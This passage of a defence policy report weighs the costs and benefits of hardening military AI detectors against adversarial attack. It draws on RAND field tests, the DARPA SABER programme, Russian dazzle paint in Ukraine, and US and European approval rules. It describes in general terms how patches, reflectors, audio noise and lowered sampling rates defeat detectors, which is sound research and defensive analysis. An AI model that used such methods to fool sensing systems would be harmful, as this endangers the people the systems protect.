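In the CSET paper *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) argues that persistent attackers "will exploit the compromises defenders make between accuracy and robustness". He illustrates the choice with two hypothetical self-driving cars, one that crashes once in a million miles and a more robust one that crashes once in 100,000. The robust car has nine more crashes per million miles in normal driving, so it is safer only if it prevents more than nine crashes from attacks over the same distance. Hoffman thinks a developer might reasonably choose the ordinary car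 if few people have the means and motive to attack it.

Hoffman's warning about persistent attackers concerns software that detects hacking, which an attacker can probe constantly. He considers autonomous weapons an easier case because engagements are intermittent and capabilities change more slowly. But in a long war with thousands of drones, an enemy gets many chances to learn which attacks work.

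### RAND's study of operational feasibility

Another way to estimate the attack rate is to assess how hard an attack would be for the enemy. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from the American research institute RAND, uses this approach. In its scenario, a US force uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable vehicle that an enemy is trying to hide.

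For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking. Patches added to the images digitally cut detection to nearly zero, but printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet (30 metres), the printed patches caused the detectors to register the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

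A pattern has to grow in proportion to its distance from the camera. A one-metre pattern that works up to 30 metres away would have to be about 250 metres wide to work against the same camera at 25,000 feet. A longer lens would reduce the size needed, but Zhang and colleagues still expect an enemy to need patches at least the size of football fields against distant surveillance aircraft. They conclude that patches are practical only for targets that rarely move.

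This is good evidence about high-altitude surveillance but much weaker evidence about small drones. The Australian team used a sheet of A0 paper to lower detection scores at an altitude of 60 metres, and many attack drones fly lower than that. The RAND detectors were also poorly suited to the scene, since two were not designed for desert and none had a category for Jeeps.

Zhang and colleagues add that video gives a detector many chances. They calculate that even if a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector will find it once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to track it. That figure corresponds to 30 frames per second and assumes that each frame is an independent chance. But successive frames look nearly the same, so the detector's failures tend to come in long runs, as they did in the AdROD road test. A truck at 15 m/s would also travel 50 metres between detections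 3.3 seconds apart.

For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots, on top of vehicles. The detector's mean average precision, the average across vehicle types, fell from 57% to 32%. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56% on such images. Reflectors also draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide, so an analyst may send an aircraft with a camera to look.

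The audio test compared an adversarial attack with cruder ways of disguising a voice. Software that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A 10% cut in the sampling rate was enough to do serious damage, and a listener would not notice the change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial noise, which its designers made to fool transcription software instead. Even so, an enemy would have little reason to use the noise, because it required full knowledge of the model and did not work reliably over the air.

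Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They did not study decoys or attackers who break into the network and alter the data directly. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get access.

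### What SABER can add

DARPA drew a more cautious conclusion from the same lack of field evidence. It said in 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and warned that the risks remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled all the data and had access to the AI's inner workings.

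The agency started SABER to replace such tests with field exercises. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, a team playing the enemy first attacks self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. The conditions are harder than in most published experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the team must consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras. The team's knowledge of the target varies between exercises, and DARPA judges the attacks by their effect on both the machine and the person supervising it.

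Such tests could measure how well an unhardened system performs under realistic attack, which is one of the four success rates in the break-even calculation. DARPA also plans to measure the computing resources the attackers use, which would help estimate what an attack costs an enemy. SABER will not directly measure how much a defence helps, because improving the defences is outside its scope, and it cannot show how often a real enemy would attack.

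The programme had produced no known public results by early December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Much of the work is secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of public results is not evidence that the attacks failed.

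### Deception of image recognition in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried to confuse image recognition since at least 2023, when they began laying tyres on the wings of bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones.

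Moore was describing how models behave in general, and she gave no example of a weapon that missed because of tyres. Tyres did not deter Ukraine's airfield strikes of June 2025, but those strikes may not have tested them against machine vision. An Associated Press report in This Is Tucson describes drones flying over Russian aircraft, some covered in tyres. CEPA, a Washington research institute, says that human operators steered the drones and that there is no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final approach.

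In late May 2026, pictures appeared showing Russian trucks painted with bold white stripes and swirls. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports at least two patterns, covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The apparent aim was to confuse AI-assisted drones such as the Hornet, which Ukraine was using against supply routes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the drone's model learned from.

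Nobody has published figures on whether the paint works. Newdick points out that it may not affect infrared cameras, and that the pattern makes the truck easier for people to spot. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the trucks doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished French news report.

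The trucks and bombers are still the best public evidence about attack rates, since they show that an army will spend effort on fooling image recognition in a real war. They are weaker evidence that it will use the attacks researchers study, because there is no sign that anyone calculated the stripes to fool a particular detector. A model hardened against small pixel changes or printed patches may recognise a striped truck no better than an ordinary model does. In that case *G* is zero or negative, and hardening is not worthwhile however many trucks the enemy paints.

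### How far laboratory results carry over

Laboratory tests tend to overstate *G* as well. Suppose only a fraction *f* of an attack's laboratory effect remains in the field. In the example, the attack then costs the ordinary model 68*f* points and the hardened one 12*f*, and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{L}{56f}$$

| Share of the laboratory effect that remains | Break-even attack rate | With ten more points lost to delay |
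|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.4% | 23% |
| 50% | 11% | 46% |
| 25% | 21% | 93% |
| 10% | 54% | Hardening never pays |

The same adjustment works if a defence counters only some of the enemy's attacks. If one attack in ten is a printed patch and the rest are dazzle paint, which the defence doesn't counter, *f* is 10%, even if the patch works as well as it did in the laboratory.

Measured values of *f* vary widely. The RAND patches had nearly their full effect when the team added them digitally and none when the drone filmed from well above 30 metres. In the simulated drone images of Shrestha and colleagues, a pattern designed to work for every vehicle, height and placement had about a seventh of the effect of one fitted to a single image. No single correction factor covers this range, so a force has to test at the heights and distances its own drones use.

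Robust accuracy also may not show which model will do best in the field, since Meyers found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world performance under attack. Deception can also succeed more often than an adversarial attack does in the laboratory, as the lower sampling rate in RAND's audio test demonstrates. A sensible estimate of *G* would include the easiest tricks an enemy might try, since it is most likely to use those.

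### Adding a second type of sensor

A force can also leave the model unhardened and protect the system around it. A printed patch that fools a colour camera does not fool radar and probably not a thermal camera. Suppose a thermal camera finds 90% of vehicles, independently of the colour camera in the example. If the system reports anything that either camera finds, its success rate is

$$1 - 0.05 \times 0.10 = 99.5\%$$

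without an attack, and 1 − 0.73 × 0.10 = 92.7% when a patch fools the colour camera. Both figures are better than the hardened model's, so on accuracy alone the second camera pays at any attack rate. It adds weight and money, which on a small drone may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

The system would also report the false detections of both cameras, and a decoy would have to fool only one of them. Requiring both cameras to agree solves that problem but makes hiding easier, since an enemy can then escape detection by fooling either one. Success would fall to 86% without an attack and 24% with one. A force therefore has to decide whether hidden vehicles or decoys worry it more before choosing how to combine the sensors.

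The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but sometimes they don't. Zhang and colleagues examined a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep tracking an object even when the sensors disagree about what it is.

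An enemy can adapt to the second sensor as well. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, said in the Modern Ghana report that the dazzle paint's success depends partly on whether Russia combines it with thermal camouflage. Adding thermal camouflage would still make the disguise more expensive, which may be enough to deter some attacks.

### Human checks and the loss of speed

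A person can easily recognise a truck with stripes on it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes.

The main objection is that human checks slow down an AI that the force bought for its speed. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article on the Australian defence website The Forge, Shaza Arif counts human review among the most effective protections but warns that it risks denying commanders the advantage they wanted. During a ten-second check, a truck at 15 m/s moves 150 metres. An enemy can also use decoys to keep the reviewers busy.

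How much the check slows an attack depends on when it happens. A Hornet operator reportedly selects a target, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then makes the final approach by itself. The delay occurs once per target, before the fastest part of the attack, and one operator may be able to supervise several drones. The objection to the check is much stronger for systems that must react within a second or two, such as missile defences, and for drones that have lost their radio link.

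Human review also stops some attacks but not others. In RAND's scenario, people review only the objects the AI reports, so they can reject a decoy but never see a vehicle hidden by a patch. Human review therefore works well with hardening. In the earlier example, hardening caused two more missed threats and one more wrongful strike per 100 encounters. If a reviewer catches every wrongful strike, only the missed threats remain, and the threshold falls to 2/55, or 3.6%, regardless of how much weight the force gives to civilian harm.

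### Secrecy

Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder to design and need not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit by attacking a simple classifier of small photographs, which was right on 73% of clean images.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
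| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

A fully informed attacker could lower accuracy by 65 points, and complete secrecy reduced that loss by only ten. The attacker who knew nothing trained a substitute model, and images altered to fool it worked nearly as well on the real one. This was a digital attack on a simple model, so secrecy might help more against printed patches, which are weaker to begin with. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting the parameters and training data first, but their figures give little support for that order, since an attacker who also knew the parameters lowered accuracy by only two more points.

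They also tried scrambling the pixels in a way an enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, accuracy on clean images fell from 73% to 53%. At best, scrambling would block every attack and raise accuracy under the least informed attack from 18% to 53%. *L* is then 20 and *G* is at most 35, so scrambling would be worthwhile only above an attack rate of 36%.

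### Replacing the model frequently

Finally, a force can assume that the enemy will fool its model, and plan to replace the model quickly when that happens. Retraining worked well against the simulated radar reflectors, and it avoids the permanent loss of accuracy that hardening causes. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the side that noticed sooner that its radar had been defeated, and replaced it faster, had the advantage. They estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to distribute. How long it takes to notice the attack depends largely on luck and on how often people check the model's work.

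Suppose the enemy changes its disguise every 30 days and the force takes ten days to notice and field a new model. The ordinary model then succeeds against 27% of disguised vehicles for a third of the time and 95% for the rest, an average of 72%. The hardened model scores 80% throughout. Its advantage against disguised vehicles is therefore about 8 points, compared with 53 without quick replacement, so hardening beats quick replacement only if the enemy uses a disguise in more than 28% of encounters.

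Replacing a model gives no protection if it takes longer than the 30 days between disguises, because each new model arrives too late. Moore warned of this in her remarks about the bombers, saying that a military may need six months to teach a model about tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day. Humphreys expects the same contest over dazzle paint, where each new pattern could require retraining on thousands of images.

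Keeping spare models ready would save time, but the spares have to differ from the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the training data among three models, so that a force could switch to another if an enemy stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and under a black-box attack each was right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

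Hurried retraining can also harm civilians. A drone could learn to target dazzle paint, since little else on the battlefield looks like it. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns in the Modern Ghana report that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may also flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

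## How defence organisations test, approve and accept the trade-off

The main public rules for military AI in the United States, Britain and Europe set no minimum for accuracy under attack and no limit on the delay that hardening can add. Under these rules, a programme tests its system and records the results, and a responsible official accepts the remaining risk. A programme could therefore field a hardened model that is too slow, or a fast one that is easy to fool, without breaking any numerical limit.

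### One detector through the US process

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the US military's general cybersecurity process to AI. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so its documents carry both names.) A hypothetical drone going through this process has the same timings as the earlier latency example. Its detector takes 15 milliseconds per frame, a filter against adversarial patches adds 12, and each frame must be processed within 33.

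The drone's owner first sets security objectives by rating how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The filter protects integrity, but the delay it adds can reduce availability when troops need the detector's output quickly. The owner should therefore count that delay as a security problem as well as a performance problem.

The team then chooses safeguards, called controls, from a national catalogue. The department's examples include access limits, code review, monitoring and checks that nobody has altered the model. Most of these are ordinary cybersecurity measures, so the team has to decide for itself whether to add a patch filter, adversarial training or something else. It can adapt the standard set of controls, but it has to document each departure and track any risk it leaves.

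After scanning and hardening the model, the team must test it again to check that its performance is still "within accepted parameters". If a scan of the computer that runs the model finds a high or critical flaw, administrators fix it and the team retests the model, because the fix might have slowed the model or changed its results. A vulnerability scan looks for known software flaws, so it would not reveal that a printed pattern can hide a truck from the model. The retest can reveal this only if the testers include such an attack.

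An authorising official then reviews the evidence. If the team could not fix a serious flaw, the official can refuse authorisation or approve the system with a written justification that describes the remaining risk. The justification goes into a plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses and how the team will deal with them. If the team skipped steps or lacks evidence, the official can grant only a limited authorisation with conditions. For this drone, the official might allow surveillance flights but not strikes until the team has tested the filter in hot weather.

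The official authorises the whole system, so individual models do not need their own authorisation. Adding a new model to an approved system usually requires a security assessment but no new authorisation, unless the official decides that the risk has changed. This lets a force quickly replace a detector that has been fooled. But a replacement with much lower robust accuracy could also enter service without a new authorisation if the assessment covered only software flaws.

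Authorising officials are "not responsible for model performance", although the department expects performance figures to inform their decisions. Responsibility for the trade-off is therefore split between the official and the programme manager, and neither has to calculate whether a defence prevents more failures than it causes. An official who would be blamed for a security failure, but not for a slow drone, may ask for too much hardening, while a programme manager under pressure to deliver may prefer too little.

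### Changes since July 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The Department criticised the previous Risk Management Framework, on which the tailoring guide is based, for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new approach has five phases, from design to operations, and replaces occasional assessments with automated, continuous monitoring.

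In early September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included the older framework, in a version dated July 2022. The department's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, still relies on the tailoring guide for the security of AI tools that write military software. The guide's steps therefore still describe the process reasonably well, though the department is moving away from one-time approvals.

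The same instruction requires each part of the department to define measurable performance benchmarks for every AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. For the drone, a benchmark could be the share of frames that miss the deadline with the filter on. The organisation responsible for the system chooses the benchmarks and their values.

The 2025 AI test guidebook left AI-specific cyber risks to a separate publication. This left another gap, which may have narrowed in March 2026, when the department issued a manual on developmental testing for cybersecurity (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon cybersecurity information centre.

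### Counting the burden of assurance in the design

By the time a team retests a hardened model, changing the design is expensive. The Department of Defense's test guidebook therefore advises programmes to bring in testers early and to include "the burden of providing assurance" when they compare designs. The most accurate design may be a poor choice if testing it takes too much time or money.

Suppose engineers can either harden a network or leave it unhardened and add runtime assurance, which switches to simpler software when a monitor detects a problem. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Suppose the hardened network needs one such series, and the runtime assurance design needs four, one each for the monitor, the simpler software, the switch and the complete system. The hardened network then needs about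 300 trials and the other design about 1,200. If each trial is a flight costing $1,000, the runtime assurance design costs about $900,000 more to test. Repeating all the tests for four new versions a year would bring the difference to $3.6 million a year, which could exceed the price of better onboard computers for the whole fleet.

Simulation can replace some of the flights, but a simulator good enough for ordinary software may not be for machine learning, because learned models can react to fine details in an image that people and conventional programs ignore. The department warns that validating a simulator for this use can be expensive and may fail. Mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour could also reduce testing, but they are harder to apply to neural networks than to software with hand-written rules.

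The department also warns that standard statistical test plans can miss a model's worst behaviour, because they test selected conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. This assumption mostly holds for aircraft, and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. But a detector may recognise a truck from 40 and 60 metres and fail at 50, and no theory predicts where the gap will be. The guidebook recommends searches in which each result determines the next test, so that testers can move towards the conditions in which the model fails.

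If the drone selects and attacks targets by itself, it also needs a separate review as an autonomous weapon. Before the drone is fielded, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A defence that takes weeks to retrain or a chip that takes weeks to redesign would make this harder to show.

### What a useful test reports

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's requirements for operational tests, which check whether a system works under realistic conditions. Testers measure how well a model withstands adversarial inputs, how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle. They must also use test data that developers never see, and live-fire tests must include poisoning, evasion and model extraction attacks.

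Several of these requirements are relevant to hardening. Testers have to run the model in a realistic environment, such as the hardware and software planned for operations, and consider whether compressing or converting it for that hardware has changed its behaviour. Measuring a model's robust accuracy on a data-centre GPU is therefore not enough if an 8-bit version will run on a small drone. But the manual does not cover generative AI, so these procedures do not apply to a military language model or its filters.

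Under the manual, each programme chooses additional measures suited to its mission. A useful report for the drone would compare how the detector performs with the defence on and off. The figures in this example are invented, except for times carried over from the earlier latency example where possible.

| Measurement on the drone's own computer | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found without an attack | 95% | 92% |
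| Vehicles found under a printed-patch attack | 27% | 80% |
| Typical time per frame | 15 ms | 27 ms |
| Time per frame under a latency attack | 22 ms | 34 ms |
| Slowest 1 frame in 1,000, cool computer | 17 ms | 30 ms |
| Slowest 1 frame in 1,000, after 30 minutes in hot air | 22 ms | 39 ms |
| Power draw | 14 W | 19 W |
| Chip temperature after 30 minutes in hot air | 78°C | 94°C |

The rows after the first three show that the drone misses the 33-millisecond deadline when it is hot or under a latency attack. Without them, the defence would seem fast enough. Many embedded computers slow down to avoid overheating, and a chip running at three quarters of its normal speed would take 36 milliseconds to do work that normally takes 27. A one-minute test on a cooled bench could easily miss this slowdown.

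Power and heat are the measurements most likely to be missing. The test guidebook mentions them for runtime assurance, but they matter just as much for a filter or an ensemble. Time per frame should cover the whole path from camera to motor, as in the safe-speed calculation.

The report also needs to describe what the attacker knew about the defence, which patterns the testers used, and the heights and distances of the flights. Otherwise, "80% under attack" could mean only that the defence resists patches designed for another detector. At least one test should use an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to get around it.

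Testers can miss the accuracy lost to hardening if the test set is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, they need about 1,050 independent images for each version of the model. They need fewer if they run both versions on the same images and compare the results image by image. The images should come from many flights, because successive video frames are not independent.

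CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a filter that lowers accuracy by three percentage points may make no difference to an operator who sees each vehicle for ten seconds, but it may matter a great deal for a drone that has half a second to choose a target.

### The dispute over speed

Testing every change this thoroughly takes time, and the US Department of War now treats delay itself as a danger. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the department states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It lists authorisations, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fielding AI, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive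 requirements not set by law.

The strategy is based on the view that the side that learns faster will win the military AI race. Commercial models improve so quickly that one approved after a year of review may already be far behind. The strategy therefore requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also calls for constant field experiments, with feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

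Security is another argument for faster approval. A slow process delays repairs as well as new features, so a detector with a known weakness stays in service longer. In RAND's test with radar reflectors, retraining restored nearly all the lost detection performance, which supports the case for fast updates.

A newer model may have the same flaws as the old one, which weakens the argument. The AdROD tests suggest that a patch that fools one detector may also fool its replacement, so a force could update its detector every month and remain vulnerable to the same patch. The strategy requires metrics for deployment speed, use and mission impact, but not for resistance to attack. An office judged on those metrics has little reason to delay a model for an adversarial test.

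Critics also question how carefully the department will carry out the checks Congress has ordered. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argued in February 2026 that a new assessment framework for AI models might focus less on safety than its legal text suggests. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports experts' warnings that commercial AI gives an enemy more vulnerabilities to exploit in military systems. It adds that licensing such software discourages the military from developing the skills to understand its risks.

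The two sides are closer on cybersecurity than on safety in general. Lawfare notes that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI. "Alignment" also usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, not whether an enemy can fool it. The strategy does not call for forces to accept weak security, but pressure to remove testing barriers could lead them to do so, because tests for misbehaviour and tests for security flaws need many of the same people and test ranges.

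The Board cannot waive operational tests for major weapons programmes, because federal law requires them. The retest after hardening appears to be required by the department's own policy instead, which makes it easier to drop.

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how long it takes. Suppose a force receives a new detector every 90 days, and a sound one finds three more vehicles per 100 than its predecessor. Some new detectors have a hidden weakness: they also find three more when nobody attacks, but 50 fewer under attack. If the enemy attacks in 10% of encounters, a weak detector finds 2.3 fewer vehicles per 100 overall than the old one. Let *q* be the chance that a new detector is weak and *d* the share of the 90 days that testing takes. If the test always finds the weakness, and the force then keeps the old detector, testing pays when

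$$q > \frac{3d}{2.3 + 3d}$$

A ten-day test is worthwhile if more than about one in eight new detectors is weak, but a 60-day test is worthwhile only if nearly half are. The strategy's argument is therefore strong against long reviews of routine updates and much weaker against short tests for the most likely attacks. CNAS proposes shortening tests by adapting the safety rules on test ranges to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life from those of crewed systems.

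### Speed of adoption and speed of inference

The strategy is about how quickly armed forces adopt new models, which is measured in days or months. This is easy to confuse with inference speed, which is measured in milliseconds or seconds. Waiving a test puts a detector into service sooner but does not make it process images faster. Removing a patch filter does make it faster, but that changes the system and should trigger another test.

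Different defences slow different things, as the earlier measurements show.

| Defence | Effect on adoption | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About ten times the training computation | None if the network stays the same size |
| PatchBlock | No retraining of the model | Adds 318 ms per image for a classifier on an Orin Nano |
| AdROD with ten detectors | About 10 hours of training on one GPU | Adds about 170 ms per frame on an AGX Xavier |
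| Pruned model on a purpose-built FPGA circuit | Time to design and test a new circuit | Makes inference faster |

A commander who wants "speed" could therefore choose different defences depending on whether the priority is quick answers or quick model updates. Adversarial training suits a fast drone whose targets rarely change. A filter that needs no retraining suits a ground station whose models change every week and whose users can wait a second for an answer. The strategy's 30-day goal covers commercial models and does not limit how many milliseconds a drone may take to detect a truck.

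### US legislation

Section 1512 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the defence department to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It must also extend or add to existing cybersecurity frameworks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department has 180 days to write the policy, until mid-June 2026, and a report on threats and protections is due by 31 August, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

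Section 1513 comes closest to addressing the trade-off between security and performance. It mandates a framework of physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI that the department buys. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors these requirements. The law could lead to calculations like those for the break-even attack rate if officials count slower inference, shorter flights and smaller fleets among the costs. An analysis that counted only contractors' spending on compliance would leave out most of what a drone loses through hardening.

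A third provision, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), creates a team to oversee AI model assessments and requires assessments of major AI systems by 2028. That is late for a force that wants new commercial models within 30 days, because a model released in 2026 could have several successors before its assessment is due.

Congress wants faster approvals too. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and technology, reports that the same act requires a quicker review for hardware and software that need authorisation. Section titles published by the House Armed Services Committee show that a House draft for fiscal year 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. An amendment in the committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* would add a three-year Army trial of automated tools that protect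 the data in its AI systems. Incident reports could eventually supply the attack rates that the break-even calculation lacks, if units can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

### Europe, Britain and the missing numbers

European countries have no common binding standard for hardening military AI. The EU's AI Act will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's guideline on trustworthiness fills part of the gap with advice. It warns about lost performance, which makes it more explicit about the trade-off than most of the American rules. Each country still decides how much loss to accept.

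Britain has a binding internal directive, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It makes senior officers responsible for AI within their organisations and requires higher-level approval for systems with greater ethical risks. Responsibility for the decision is therefore clearer than in the United States, where it is divided between the authorising official and the programme manager. Senior officers still need test results to judge whether a defence is worth the delay it adds, and the directive gives no figure to compare those results with.

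| Document | Numerical limits | Who sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense tailoring guide | None for performance | System owner and authorising official |
| Department of Defense test guidebook | None for performance | Programme, advised by testers |
| Department of Defense operational test manual | None for performance | Programme and its test team |
| Department of War software instruction | None for AI performance | The organisation responsible for the system |
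| Department of War AI strategy | 30 days to deploy new commercial models | Senior officials, with a preference for speed |
| US law, sections 1512 and 1513 | Deadlines for the policy and report | The department, weighing costs against benefits |
| European Defence Agency guideline | None for performance | Each country |
| British JSP 936 | None for performance | Project team and senior officers |

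A universal limit would make little sense, because a delay of 0.2 seconds that barely slows one drone could make a missile defence useless. But unless each programme sets its own limits, no retest result can count as a failure. The test guidebook warns against vague goals such as detecting targets "as well as humans", because the phrase could refer to the best person or the average one.

For the drone, a usable contract might require the detector to find at least 90% of vehicles without an attack and 75% under a specified patch attack. It might also require that, after half an hour in hot air, no more than one frame in 1,000 takes longer than 33 milliseconds to process. The hardened detector in the example would meet both accuracy requirements but miss the time limit. The contract also has to give the government's testers access to the model and its training data. Otherwise they have to attack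 the detector without being able to examine the model, while an enemy who captures the drone may be able to do so.
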